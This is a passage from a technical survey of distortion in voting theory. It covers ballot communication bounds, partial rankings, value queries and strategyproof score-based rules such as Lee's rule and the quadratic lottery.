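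A rule with distortion at most t/2 must therefore give probability at least 1/t to an alternative that is in more than one set. So the t people can solve their problem by filling in the ballots, computing the rule's lottery and checking the alternatives with probability 1/t or more, of which there are at most t. Mandal and colleagues prove that any method that always gives the right answer requires the people to exchange at least m bits in total. Since t is proportional to d, each ballot must carry at least order m/d bits.

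The bound holds even for rules that use a lottery, and PrefThreshold matches it up to logarithmic factors while choosing a single winner without one. A lottery can therefore save only logarithmic factors when the ballot question is well chosen. It helps far more with ranked ballots, where it makes up for some of the information the ballots omit.

The organiser can also draw a question at random and put it to everyone, as with the random thresholds of the previous section. The best possible ballot length is then about m/d³ bits. The lower bound follows from the same construction with two changes. Methods that may occasionally err need only order m/t bits in total, and the people must repeat the vote about t times with fresh questions, because each vote finds the common alternative with probability only about 1/t. The t repetitions of t ballots must therefore carry at least order m/t bits in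 total, or m/t³ per ballot.

| Target distortion | Bits, fixed question | Bits, random question |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | m | m |
| m^(1/4) | m^(3/4) | m^(1/4) |
| m^(1/3) | m^(2/3) | logarithmic factors only |
| √m | √m | logarithmic factors only |

Every cell in the table omits logarithmic factors. Random questions help most when the distortion target is modest and hardly help when it is a constant. As of August 2026, *Draw, Then Draw* (2026) still gives these two growth rates as the state of the art.

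### Sampling from totals nobody knows

The rule that reaches m/d³ elects the best of a small random sample of alternatives. Drawing the sample requires a compressed summary of every alternative's total welfare, although each voter knows only their own utilities.

Each voter computes a short list of numbers, called a linear sketch, by multiplying their utilities by published random factors and adding up published groups of the results. Because the computation only multiplies and adds, the sum of all voters' sketches is the sketch of the alternatives' total utilities, or welfare. From that sum, the counter can draw one alternative with probability proportional to the square of its welfare and estimate that welfare to within a factor of 2. The rule collects 4m/d³ independent sketches from each voter and elects the sampled alternative with the highest estimate.

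The distortion is of order d because of the best alternative's share of the sum of all squared welfares.

- If a's share is at least 3d²/(4m), then a turns up among the 4m/d³ samples with probability at least about 1/d. The expected welfare of the winner is then at least of order 1/d times that of a.
- If a's share is smaller, no alternative stands out. Alternatives with shares below 1/(2m) make up at most half of the total, so at least half of the time a sample has a larger share than that. Its welfare is then more than 0.8/d times that of a.

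Sampling in proportion to welfare rather than its square would take about m/d² samples by the same argument. Squaring makes the best alternative stand out more.

This rule is of theoretical interest, but it would not shorten ballots in an election of realistic size. With 1,000 alternatives, the formula for a single sketch gives about 4,000 bits, even before its constant factor is included. Grading every alternative takes about 3,500 bits and guarantees a distortion of about 4.

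### How many places should voters rank?

Few organisers would ask voters for a sketch, but many elections ask for only part of a ranking. According to *Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting* (2026), voters rank up to five candidates in New York City and up to ten in San Francisco. Borodin, Halpern and colleagues, in *Distortion in Voting with Top-t Preferences* (2022), calculate how much a lottery loses when voters rank only their first t choices. The best possible distortion is

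Θ(max(√m, m/t)).

With m alternatives, distortion falls from order m when voters rank only their top choice to order √m when they rank their top √m, and then stops falling. Ranking five alternatives is enough to reach order √m when there are up to 25, and ranking ten is enough for up to 100.

No rule can achieve distortion below order m/t, because a voter may value an unlisted alternative as much as the listed ones. Suppose the alternatives form m/t blocks of t, and an equal share of the voters lists each block. Any lottery gives some alternative z a probability of at most 1/m. Every voter who did not list z may value it and their t listed alternatives at 1/(t + 1) each. Then z has a total value of about n/t, while every other alternative has a total value of at most n/m.

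The harmonic rule almost reaches the bound if voters give points only to the alternatives they list. Each unlisted alternative is worth at most 1/t to a voter, so an alternative's welfare is at most its points plus n/t. The resulting distortion is O(max(√(m log t), m/t)).

The Stable Lottery Rule removes the remaining logarithm. Borodin and colleagues fill in the missing places on every ballot arbitrarily and run the rule as if the rankings were complete. The arbitrary order can cause errors only for voters who list no committee member. Such a voter may value the best alternative more than any committee member, but if the best alternative is also unlisted, the voter values it at no more than 1/t. This adds at most n/t to the loss of welfare, and the distortion is at most 4 times the larger of √m and m/t.

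With a lottery, ranking t places gives distortion of order m/t for t up to √m and takes at most t log m bits. This matches the m/d limit for fixed questions up to a logarithm, so ranking the first √m places is a nearly optimal use of bits. The other m − √m places make up almost all of a long ranking but do not improve the growth rate of distortion. Without a lottery, even ranking a second place cannot improve it, so the √m guarantee doesn't apply to the single-winner elections in New York City and San Francisco.

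Better questions have a larger advantage over rankings when a group elects a committee. If the committee has k members and each voter cares only about their favourite member, Mandal and colleagues show that the necessary ballot length falls to about m/(kd) bits for a fixed question and m/(kd³) for a random one. Larger committees thus need shorter ballots, even though the best committee also gets better as k grows. With full rankings and a lottery, Borodin and colleagues show that the best distortion is Θ(min(m/k, √m)), so the guarantee stays at order √m until the committee has more than √m members. For short rankings and small committees, the best growth rate of distortion is still unknown.

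### What a bit count leaves out

Mandal and colleagues describe bits as an "extremely crude measure" of the burden on voters. People may find a ballot with many possible answers easier than one with few. Most people can rank ten films, which takes 22 bits, but few could answer the one-bit question of whether their favourite film is worth more than 30 per cent of their total utility.

The model also counts only what voters send back, so the organiser can publish a question of any length without adding to the count. The random factors behind the sketches would fill many pages. Borodin and colleagues cite the difficulty of such questions as a reason to study short rankings instead.

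Software has no such difficulty, but the number of bits it must send can be the main constraint. *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication* (Caragiannis and Procaccia, 2010) gives the example of rovers on Mars that must choose among a million joint plans over a weak radio link. Each rover would need about 20 million bits to report a utility between one and a million for every plan, but only 20 bits to name one plan.

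### When voters get different questions

The lower bounds assume that voters with the same utilities always cast the same ballot. A million such voters then reveal no more about their utilities than one of them would. If they can cast different ballots, each ballot gives new evidence about those utilities, and the bounds no longer hold.

Caragiannis and Procaccia use this in an embedding, their term for a rule that turns utilities into votes. Each voter votes for one alternative, chosen at random with probability equal to its utility. An alternative's expected number of votes then equals its welfare, so the alternative with the most votes is likely to have close to the highest welfare. The ballot takes log m bits. With ballots of that length, a fixed question cannot achieve distortion below order m² for a single winner. The organiser could get the same result as the embedding by drawing a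 number between 0 and 1 for each voter and asking which alternative it falls on when the voter's utilities are laid end to end.

The distortion now depends on the number of voters n, and is bounded by a constant once n is about m ln m, where m is the number of alternatives. With ten alternatives, the guarantee is 1.62 for 10,000 voters and 1.05 for a million. With only as many voters as alternatives, the distortion can be nearly √m, because an alternative worth little can get two votes by chance and tie with the best.

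Bhaskar, Dani and Ghosh (2018), in *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization in Multi-Winner Elections*, use approval ballots with a separate threshold for each voter, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A voter then approves an alternative with probability equal to the voter's utility for it, so the number of approvals an alternative receives is an unbiased estimate of its welfare. With separate thresholds, the distortion approaches 1 as the number of voters grows, which a common threshold cannot achieve.

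Their theorem for participatory budgeting, with m projects and n voters, guarantees a share 1 − δ of the best possible welfare with probability at least 1 − 1/n, where δ = m²√(2 ln(2mn)/n). With ten projects and a million voters, δ is 0.58, so the guarantee is weak even for a large city. For a single winner, the same argument works with m in place of m², which lowers δ to about 0.06 for the same m and n.

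Bhaskar and colleagues go further and ask each voter for one bit, which is whether a randomly chosen alternative is worth at least a randomly chosen amount to them. Mandal and colleagues calculated in 2019 that O(m⁵ log m) such answers are enough for constant distortion. That number doesn't depend on the size of the electorate, so the average number of bits per voter falls towards zero as the electorate grows. The m/d bound also doesn't cover the exact utilities that Amanatidis and colleagues add to rankings, since one exact number can contain unlimited information.

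In 2020 Mandal and colleagues defended their assumption of a common ballot by arguing that it is natural and that most real elections use one. Separate questions are also harder to justify to voters. If each voter gets a separate random threshold, a voter who values ten projects equally approves all ten with probability 1/10 and none with probability 9/10. The count is accurate across a large electorate, but most voters with those preferences would hand in a blank ballot.

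## What do a few numbers added to a ranking achieve?

An organiser who already collects rankings could also ask voters a few questions about strength of preference. Amanatidis and colleagues study two kinds of question. In a value query, a voter reports what one alternative is worth to them. In a comparison query, a voter reports whether alternative a is worth at least x times as much to them as alternative b. With x = 1/2, a risk-neutral voter can answer by deciding whether they would rather have a for certain or a 50% chance of b.

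Two value queries are enough to answer any comparison, but no number of comparisons shows how much a voter cares about the election as a whole. Value queries can therefore give distortion guarantees without unit-sum or any other normalisation, as long as all voters answer in a common unit, such as money or hours saved. The rules below pick a single winner unless a lottery is mentioned.

The simplest method asks every voter how much they value each of their first t choices and elects the alternative with the highest total. This is the PrefThreshold rule of the previous section with exact values instead of grades, and the same argument shows that its distortion is at most 1 + (m − 1)/t. One question per voter reduces the distortion from unbounded to at most m, but constant distortion requires a number of questions per voter proportional to m.

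### Searching for the drops in value

A better method uses the ranking to skip questions. A voter's values never rise going down the ranking, so if the fourth choice is worth at least half as much as the first, the second and third are too. A binary search, which halves the remaining range with each question, can therefore find the lowest-ranked alternative above any chosen value.

Suppose a voter ranks eight alternatives from a to h, with true values of 40, 30, 22, 15, 12, 8, 3 and 1. The algorithm finds the last alternative worth at least half as much as a, and the last worth at least a quarter as much.

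1. It asks about a. The answer is 40, so the two cut-offs are 20 and 10.
2. It asks about e. The answer is 12, so the first cut-off falls above e and the second falls below it.
3. It asks about c. The answer is 22, so the first cut-off falls below c.
4. It asks about d. The answer is 15, so the first cut-off falls between c and d.
5. It asks about g. The answer is 3, so the second cut-off falls between e and g.
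6. It asks about f. The answer is 8, so the second cut-off falls between e and f.

The algorithm then credits the voter with 40 for a, 20 each for b and c, 10 each for d and e, and nothing for the rest. It does the same for all voters and elects the alternative with the highest total credit.

In general, the algorithm uses k cut-offs, at 1/δ, 1/δ² and so on down to 1/δ^k of the favourite's value, where δ = m^(1/(k+1)). With eight alternatives and k = 2, δ is 2. Let w be the winner and a the best alternative. Two groups of voters contribute to the welfare of a:

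- Some voters value a above the lowest cut-off. They value it at no more than δ times the credit they give it, and a has no more credit than w. Credit never exceeds true value, so these voters contribute at most δ times the welfare of w.
- The others value a at less than δ/m of their favourite. Each favourite gets its full value as credit, so the voters who rank any one alternative first cannot value it at more than w's welfare in total. All favourites together are then worth at most m times the welfare of w, and this group also contributes at most δ times that welfare.

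With k cut-offs, the distortion is at most 2δ = 2m^(1/(k+1)). With log m cut-offs, δ is below 2, so the distortion is below 4. Finding each cut-off takes about log m queries, so constant distortion takes O(log² m) queries in total. A single cut-off takes O(log m) queries and gives distortion 2√m, the same as the Stable Lottery Rule's guarantee but without a lottery or a normalisation.

For 1,000 alternatives, the guarantees compare as follows with those of the simple method.

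| Cut-offs | Questions per voter, at most | Distortion with searches | Distortion if the same questions go to the first choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 63 | 92 |
| 2 | 21 | 20 | 49 |
| 4 | 41 | 8.0 | 25 |
| 10 | 101 | 3.7 | 11 |

With 100 alternatives, one search takes eight questions and guarantees a distortion of at most 20, whereas asking about the first eight choices guarantees at most 13.4. The search is worthwhile only when rankings are long or there are several cut-offs.

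Voters can give approximate answers. Amanatidis and colleagues note that if every answer is within a constant factor of the truth, the distortion grows only by a constant factor.

### Replacing the numbers with comparisons

After the first question, the algorithm needs only comparisons, such as whether e is worth at least half as much as a. Under unit-range utilities it can skip the first question, because each voter's favourite is worth 1.

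Under unit-sum utilities, the comparisons give a rough estimate of the favourite's value. In the example, b and c are worth between half of a and all of it, d and e between a quarter and a half, and the other three less than a quarter. Since the eight utilities add up to 1, a must be worth between 1/4.75 (0.21) and 1/2.5 (0.40). Its true value is 40/131 (0.31). Closer cut-offs narrow the range, and O(log² m) comparisons are enough to estimate the value to within any chosen percentage. Voters with unit-sum utilities therefore don't need to report any numbers for a rule to achieve constant distortion.

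### How many questions are necessary

With one value query per voter and no normalisation, the best possible distortion is of order m. A rule has to query each voter's favourite, since a favourite it skips may be worth more than everything else in the election, and this leaves it with no information about the value of second choices. Under unit-sum utilities, Amanatidis and colleagues prove only a lower bound of order √m for one query.

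They also prove that constant distortion takes more than order log m/log log m value queries per voter. *Beyond the worst case* (Caragiannis and Fehrs, 2023) raises this to order log m. Its proof uses an election with as many voters as alternatives, in which the rankings are rotations of one another. If the rule asks each voter λ questions, each ranking starts with 2λ blocks of alternatives. Each block is longer than the one before by a factor of s = m^(1/(3λ)), and its value is lower by the same factor. A question about an alternative in a block always returns that block's value. In every block the rule did not ask about, the true values are s times higher, unless the block contains the winner. The rule can check only half of the blocks, so the average alternative is worth at least s/8 times as much as the winner.

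If λ is small compared with log m, this ratio grows without limit, but slowly. With two queries and a million alternatives, it is only 1.25. The number of value queries needed for constant distortion is between order log m and order log² m, and Amanatidis and colleagues conjecture that order log m is enough.

### What each extra question adds

The clearest evidence comes from matching n people with n items, such as doctors with offices. The best method that uses only rankings has distortion of order √n, and it needs both a lottery and normalised utilities. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Roll the Dice, Ask Twice*, achieve the same growth with two value queries per person and neither of those aids:

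1. Ask all n people what their favourite item is worth.
2. Make √n copies of every item on paper, and let people take turns to pick their favourite among the remaining copies.
3. Ask what each person's pick is worth.
4. Choose the matching with the highest total of known values.

At most √n people pick the same item, so some matching achieves at least 1/√n of the picks' total value. No matching gives more than √n people an item they prefer to their pick. Together, these two facts limit the distortion to 1 + 2√n.

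Ebadian and Shah (2025), in *Every Bit Helps*, extend the method to λ questions. Each round makes fewer copies than the last, and the people who gave the highest value in the previous round pick first. The distortion is at most λ × n^(1/λ), and for any constant number of questions no method has a better growth rate. With 1,000 people, the formula gives:

| Questions per person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
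|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion, at most | 1,000 | 63 | 30 | 22 | 20 | 19 | 18.8 |

The second question does far more than any later one, and the formula begins to rise after the seventh.

For voting, Ebadian and Shah replace the copies with stable committees, the shortlists behind the Stable Lottery Rule. In the second round, each voter's weight is proportional to the value they give their favourite alternative. The rule finds a shortlist such that, for any alternative left off it, the voters who prefer that alternative to everything on the shortlist have little total weight. All voters then report how much they value their favourite on the shortlist. With λ questions, the distortion is O(m^(1/λ)) for constant λ, which is again the best possible growth, and with log m questions it is O(log m).

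The bounds have much larger constants for voting than for matching. The known guarantee for weighted voters allows 32 times as many unrepresented voters as exact stability does. With two questions and the best shortlist size, the bound is about 11√m, which improves on the single-question bound of m only when there are more than about 130 alternatives.

The bounds also depend on the smaller of n and m. If five people choose among 100 alternatives, at most five alternatives are anyone's favourite, so asking each person how much their favourite is worth guarantees distortion of at most 5.

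### Marking strong preferences

Voters can also show how strong a preference is within the ranking itself. In *Voting with Intensive Preferences*, Kahng, Latifian and Shah study ballots where voters can write ≫ between neighbouring alternatives to mark a strong preference. For example, a vegetarian might rank four restaurants b > d ≫ c > a because only b and d have good options for her. The mark means that the voter's utility for the lower alternative is at most α times their utility for the upper one, where α is between 0 and 1. Each voter's utilities sum to 1.

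Optional marks do not improve the worst-case bounds, because voters may not use them. The marks help more if all voters have strong preferences. When every voter marks the gap between first and second choice, plurality has distortion of order α²m² + 1, and no deterministic rule achieves a lower order. With 100 alternatives, plurality's bound falls from 5,001 to about 1,700 for α = 1/2 and to about 110 for α = 1/10. When every voter marks every gap, plurality's distortion falls to order m for any fixed α below 1.

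Marks with a fixed α do not help lotteries. Kahng and colleagues leave open the case in which every voter marks every gap, but the election that gave the √m lower bound for approval utilities settles it. In that election, every voter has a different first choice, and any lottery gives some second choice z, shared by √n voters, a probability of at most 1/√n. With α = 1/2, the voters who rank z second may value their top two at 2/3 and 1/3, while everyone else values only their first choice. Then z is worth √n/3 and the lottery at most 4/3, so the distortion is at least √n/4, which grows like √m.

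The table shows the best possible growth for α = 1/2.

| Ballot | One winner | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ranking | Θ(m²) | Θ(√m) |
| Ranking with optional marks | Θ(m²) | Θ(√m) |
| Every voter marks the first gap | Θ(m²) | Θ(√m) |
| Every voter marks every gap | Θ(m) | Θ(√m) |
| Voters must mark every strong preference | Θ(m²) | Θ(√m) |

The last row is the only one in which an organiser demands more information, since the two rows above it assume that voters have strong preferences. When marks are compulsory, an unmarked gap also means that the lower alternative is worth at least α times the upper one. For a single winner, the lower bound on distortion is smallest, of order m^(5/4), when α is about 1/m^(1/4). No choice of α can therefore bring the distortion down to order m, which answers a question raised by Kahng and colleagues.

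Compulsory marks amount to m − 1 comparison queries. For long rankings, this is far more than the O(log² m) queries that give constant distortion, but the marks achieve less because they compare only adjacent alternatives. If each alternative is worth 0.6 times the one above it and α is 1/2, the voter marks no gap, yet the eleventh choice is worth less than 1 per cent of the first.

Ignoring the marks can still lead to much higher distortion. Suppose 100 of 10,000 alternatives share the first places equally, and the other alternatives are spread evenly over the lower places. Only the supporters of one of the 100, a, mark their preferences as strong, and they do so in every gap. With α = 1/2, electing a has distortion of at most 4. A lottery that ignores the marks cannot single out a, and its distortion can be at least 50.

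### One question when preferences are random

The bounds so far are for worst-case utilities. Caragiannis and Fehrs also study the average case under the impartial culture model, in which every voter's value for every alternative is an independent draw from the same distribution. They define average distortion as the expected welfare of the best alternative divided by the expected welfare of the winner.

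Rankings can be nearly useless even when values are drawn at random. Suppose there are n voters and m alternatives, and each value is 1 with probability 1/(nm) and 0 otherwise. On average, one voter likes one alternative, and the other voters are indifferent and rank at random. Every rule that uses only rankings, with or without a lottery, then has average distortion of order m, which is no better than ignoring the ballots.

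One value query per voter is enough for constant average distortion when each value is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. With m alternatives, a voter likes pm of them on average. The rule queries each voter's value for the alternative in position pm, rounded down, or for the first choice if pm is below 1. If that value is 1, every alternative the voter ranks higher is also worth 1. The rule elects the alternative with the most known 1s, and its average distortion is at most 27 for any p and m. In the worst case, any rule that names one winner after one query per voter still has distortion of order √m or more, even when all values are 0 or 1.

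For other distributions, Caragiannis and Fehrs draw a random threshold and treat values above it as 1. The average distortion is O(log m + log(σ²/μ²)), where μ is the mean of the distribution and σ² its variance. This gives O(log m) for the exponential distribution, but picking an alternative at random also achieves this bound. The best of m exponential values averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m times the mean, so a random pick has average distortion of at most 5.2 with 100 alternatives. The query helps most when a few voters care a great deal and most hardly care at all.

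The result depends heavily on the model, which assumes that the organiser knows the distribution and that draws are independent. Independence rules out any tendency for voters to like the same alternatives.

### Which of these fit on a ballot?

A ballot has to put the same instructions to everyone at once, which some of these methods cannot do.

| Addition to the ranking | How voters would answer |
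|---|---|
| Values of the first few choices | On the ballot |
| Marks for strong preferences | On the ballot |
| Value of the alternative in one fixed position | On the ballot, if the organiser knows the distribution of values |
| Binary search, with values or comparisons | In an interview, probably by software, because each question depends on the voter's earlier answers |
| Ebadian and Shah's method | In successive rounds, because each question after the first depends on everyone's earlier answers |

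Amanatidis and colleagues prove that, when values are not normalised, any rule that asks for the values at the same t positions on every ballot has distortion of at least order m/t. The organiser therefore could not avoid the interview by fixing the positions in advance.

But voters could carry out the search themselves. The voter in the example would write 40 next to a, then draw one line below the last alternative worth at least half as much and another below the last worth at least a quarter. This gives the counter the same credits as the six questions. With 100 alternatives, one number and seven lines would guarantee distortion below 4 without assuming normalised utilities. The threshold ballots of Latifian and colleagues achieve 4.3 with seven thresholds and no ranking, but they require unit-sum utilities. The bounds for both formats assume people can judge such proportions to within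 a constant factor, which none of these papers tests.

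## What can score ballots achieve when voters may misreport?

A score ballot can contain everything needed to find the best alternative, but only if voters fill it in honestly. Electing the alternative with the highest total score gives voters reasons to misreport. Suppose three of five voters value a at 1, b at 0.4 and c at 0, and the other two value only b, at 1. If all five report honestly, b wins with 3.2 points to a's 3. If one of the first three scores b at 0 instead, b falls to 2.8 and a wins, so that voter gets an alternative they value at 1 rather than 0.4.

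Welfare can fall much further when many voters exaggerate. Suppose 51 of 100 voters value a at 1 and b at 0.9, and the other 49 value a at 0 and b at 1. Then b is worth 94.9 in total and a only 51. If the 51 voters all score b at 0, a wins by 51 to 49 and the voters get little more than half of the available welfare. The score ballots then contain no more information than first-choice ballots.

A strategyproof rule removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it also limits how the rule can use the scores.

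### A single winner

Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a deterministic strategyproof rule can elect any of three or more alternatives, it is a dictatorship, meaning it always elects the same voter's favourite. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen note that this remains true when voters submit scores. Using a rule that can never elect some alternative does not help, because that alternative may be the only one anyone values.

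Under unit-sum utilities, the dictator's favourite is worth at least 1/m to the dictator. The other n − 1 voters may all value it at 0 and another alternative at 1, so the distortion is m(n − 1) + 1. Under unit-range utilities, the favourite is worth 1 to the dictator, and the distortion is n. Both distortions grow with n, whereas plurality's does not.

Bhaskar and Ghosh (2018), in *On the Welfare of Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, state the unit-sum result as Θ(mn). Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris (2023), in *Revisiting the Distortion of Distributed Voting*, find the same growth when each district chooses a representative and the rule picks the winner from these representatives.

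### Two alternatives

Strategyproof rules that use lotteries need not be dictatorial, but with two alternatives they still cannot use scores. A voter who prefers a wants a to win with the highest possible probability, however mild the preference. If some scores gave a a better chance than others, every supporter of a would submit those scores. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that any strategyproof rule for two alternatives must depend only on which alternative each voter prefers, so the best distortion under unit-sum utilities is 3/2, the same as for rankings.

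Score ballots can achieve more under a weaker standard. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, measure expected welfare when voters' valuations are drawn independently, possibly from different distributions. With two voters, a majority rule is always best. With three or more, rules that use preference intensity sometimes give higher expected welfare than every rule that ignores it. By the argument above, such rules cannot be strategyproof in the strict sense.

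With three alternatives, a voter's scores can affect a strategyproof lottery because the voter faces a trade-off. Giving the second choice a higher score can lower the third choice's chance of winning, but also the first choice's.

### The m^(2/3) limit under unit-range utilities

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen use range voting with honest ballots as their benchmark and ask how close a strategyproof lottery can come to it. They rely on another theorem of Gibbard's, from 1977, which shows that every strategyproof rule based on rankings is a lottery over rules that depend on only one voter's ballot and rules that can elect only one of two fixed alternatives.

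An election with 1,001 alternatives, one of them called z, shows why such rules do badly. A thousand voters each value a different alternative at 1 and everything else at almost nothing, and they all rank z last. Another hundred voters each value ten alternatives at almost 1 and z just below them, and their sets of ten do not overlap. The total value of z is then almost 100, while that of every other alternative is about 2.

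- A rule that picks two alternatives at random and holds a vote between them includes z with probability 2/1,001.
- A rule that consults a random voter reaches one of z's supporters with probability 1/11. That voter ranks ten alternatives above z, so z wins with probability at most 1/11. If z had a better chance than an alternative ranked above it, the voter could gain by swapping the two on the ballot.

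The second kind of rule elects z less than 1 per cent of the time, so its expected welfare is below 3 and its distortion is about 34 or more. This argument assumes that the rule treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike, but randomly shuffling the names of voters and alternatives gives any rule this property without raising its distortion. In general, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove that the distortion is at least m^(2/3)/5 when there are m ≥ 20 alternatives.

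This limit covers all strategyproof rules based on rankings. It also covers rules that use the scores of one randomly chosen voter, because the swapping argument also applies to scores. It does not cover strategyproof rules that combine several voters' scores.

For those, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen give much weaker bounds. Suppose voters 1 and 2 value b at 1 and c at 0, voter 3 values c at 1 and b at 0, and the three value a at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8. The total value of a is 2.3 and that of b is 2. A rule that always secures 94 per cent of the best welfare must elect a with probability at least 0.54, which gives voter 1 at most 0.838. If voter 1 reports a as almost worthless, b appears best, and the rule must then choose a lottery worth at least 0.88 to voter 1. Voter 1 therefore gains by lying, so every strategyproof rule has distortion above 1/0.94, or about 1.06.

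If voters may value alternatives equally, the distortion must be at least of order log m/log log m. But the proof works only when there are far more alternatives than voters, such as 59,049 for nine voters. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen leave open whether a strategyproof rule that combines several voters' scores can beat m^(2/3) under unit-range.

### Lee's rule

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen's own lottery has distortion at most 2.7 × m^(3/4). Lee (2019), in *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes*, closed the gap with a simple rule. In the version that Ebadian and colleagues give, it works as follows:

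1. With probability 1/2, elect an alternative uniformly at random.
2. Otherwise, pick a random voter and elect one of that voter's top m^(1/3) alternatives, each with the same probability.

Voters only need to tick their m^(1/3) favourite alternatives, without ranking them. With 1,000 alternatives, each voter ticks ten. A voter cannot gain by ticking an alternative they like less in place of one they like more.

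To see why the rule works, let k = m^(1/3), and let a be the best alternative. In the worst case all utilities are 0 or 1, so a's welfare is the number y of voters who approve it. Suppose F of them have a among their top k. The other y − F supporters approve at least k alternatives besides a, so all voters together approve at least n + k(y − F). The uniform half of the rule therefore contributes at least (n + k(y − F))/(2m) to expected welfare. The other half elects a with probability at least F/(2nk), which contributes at least Fy/(2nk). Dividing the sum by y and writing t for ky/n gives

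1/(2k²) × [1/t + (1 − F/y) + t × F/y].

If t is at least 1, the last two terms in the brackets add up to at least 1. If t is below 1, the first term exceeds 1. The sum in the brackets therefore exceeds 1 in both cases, and the distortion is below 2k² = 2m^(2/3).

The bound depends on the uniform half. Lee's paper uses random dictatorship instead, and that version does not achieve the bound. Suppose there are a million alternatives, so k = 100. A tenth of the n voters approve 101 alternatives each, including an alternative a that they all rank last among the 101. Their other approvals are spread evenly over half of the alternatives. Each remaining voter approves one alternative from the other half, fills the next 99 places from that half too, and ranks a last. The rule never elects a, which is worth n/10, and the alternative it elects is worth about n/276,000 on average. The distortion is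 therefore about 27,600, above the 20,000 that the uniform version guarantees. In elections of this form, the distortion of Lee's version grows like m^(5/6).

With ranked ballots, strategyproofness thus raises the best unit-range distortion from order √m to order m^(2/3). Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this increase to differences in voters' total utility. In the example with 1,001 alternatives, each of z's supporters values eleven alternatives highly and everyone else values one. But a strategyproof rule cannot give z's supporters more influence.

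Ebadian and colleagues note that the m^(2/3) limit also holds for approval utilities when voters submit rankings. Approval ballots remove this limit. If every utility is 0 or 1, a voter cannot gain by withholding a tick from an alternative they like or adding one to an alternative they don't. Electing the most approved alternative is then strategyproof and has distortion 1. This argument fails when voters like alternatives to different degrees, since a voter who values a at 1 and b at 0.9 may gain by ticking only a.

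### Three alternatives

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen calculate much tighter figures for three alternatives under unit-range utilities. The table converts their results to distortion for large electorates.

| Strategyproof rule | Distortion |
|---|---|
| Elect a random alternative | 3 |
| Random dictatorship | 2 |
| Majority vote between two random alternatives | 2 |
| Best rule that reads one random voter's ranking | 1.64 |
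| Best rule that reads all rankings | between 1.56 and 1.62 |
| Best rule that reads one random voter's scores | between 1.33 and 1.52 |
| Best rule that reads all scores | between 1.06 and 1.52 |

For very small electorates, the lowest distortion achievable from rankings is known exactly. It is 1.5 with two, three or four voters and about 1.545 with five.

So one random voter's scores are worth more than everybody's rankings. The rule behind this result uses Feige and Tennenholtz's quadratic lottery. It picks a random voter, whose ballot gives 1 to the first choice, α to the second and 0 to the third, and elects them with probabilities

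(4 − α²)/6, (1 + 2α)/6 and (1 − α)²/6.

Under the quadratic lottery, a voter who values the second choice at v and reports α expects a utility of (4 − α² + v(1 + 2α))/6. This is highest when α = v, so the voter does best by reporting honestly. A voter who cares only about the first choice gets it with probability 2/3, and one who likes the top two equally gets each with probability 1/2. On its own, the quadratic lottery has distortion 1.62. Using random dictatorship instead 29 per cent of the time lowers the distortion below 1.52.

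### Unit-sum utilities

The harmonic rule is strategyproof because half the time it ignores the ballots, and otherwise it picks a random voter and chooses an alternative, with smaller chances for those the voter ranks lower. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that its distortion, of order √(m log m), is the best possible for strategyproof rules based on rankings.

The proof shows why the harmonic weights are hard to avoid. Write γ for √(m log m). For each position r up to 2m/γ, the proof uses an election in which a share rγ/(2m) of the voters rank x in position r and value their top r alternatives at 1/r each. The other voters are indifferent and rank x last. Then x is worth at least nγ/(2m), and every other alternative at most about 2n/m. To keep the distortion below γ/8, a rule must elect a random voter's choice in position r with probability at least 8/(r log m). These probabilities are fixed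 before the rule receives the ballots, so the bound must hold at every position. But then the probabilities would add up to at least 2, which is impossible.

The same approach extends to other elections. Bhaskar and colleagues give strategyproof rules with distortion O(√(m log m)) for choosing k winners and O(√m log m) for participatory budgeting. Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris show that districts of equal size do not worsen the harmonic rule's distortion, because picking a random voter from a random district is equivalent to picking a random voter from the whole electorate.

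Full scores could improve the unit-sum guarantee only slightly. Bhaskar and Ghosh prove that every strategyproof lottery has distortion of at least order √m, even if it uses every voter's exact utilities. The harmonic rule is therefore within a factor of order √(log m) of the best strategyproof rule that uses scores. For 1,000 alternatives, √(log m) is about 2.6.

Bhaskar and Ghosh also consider strategyproof rules that are unanimous, meaning that they must elect an alternative for certain if every voter prefers it to all others. These rules have distortion of at least order m. The harmonic rule is not unanimous, because with probability one half it picks an alternative uniformly at random and so can elect one that everyone dislikes. Random dictatorship is unanimous and strategyproof and has distortion of at most order m√m, so the best possible distortion for these rules is between order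 m and order m√m.

The table collects the best strategyproof guarantees for three or more alternatives.

| What the rule reads and names | Unit-sum | Unit-range |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings or scores, one winner | m(n − 1) + 1 | n |
| Rankings, lottery | Θ(√(m log m)) | Θ(m^(2/3)) |
| One random voter's scores, lottery | between √m and √(m log m) | Θ(m^(2/3)) |
| All scores, lottery | between √m and √(m log m) | between 1.06 and order m^(2/3) |

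Under strict strategyproofness, scores therefore have little advantage over rankings in the worst case. A large advantage remains possible only in the last cell.

### Hyperspherical rules

Bhaskar and Ghosh looked for strategyproof rules that use scores in ways no ranking rule could. They call the result randomised hyperspherical mechanisms.

A simple example shows how such a rule can be strategyproof. The rule picks a voter at random and subtracts the voter's average score from each of their scores, which gives a direction. It then starts from the uniform lottery over the m alternatives and moves a fixed distance in that direction, so the possible lotteries form a sphere around the uniform one. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so the voter's favorite lottery on the sphere is the one in the direction of their true utilities, and reporting those utilities selects it.

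With four alternatives and the largest distance that keeps all probabilities non-negative, a voter who scores a, b and c at about 1 and d at 0 gets the lottery (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). A voter who scores a at 1 and the others at about 0 gets (1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6). If a voter switches from the first ballot to the second and also moves c from just below b to just above it, the ranking changes only by swapping b and c. Yet c's probability halves even though c has moved up, and the probabilities of a and d change too.

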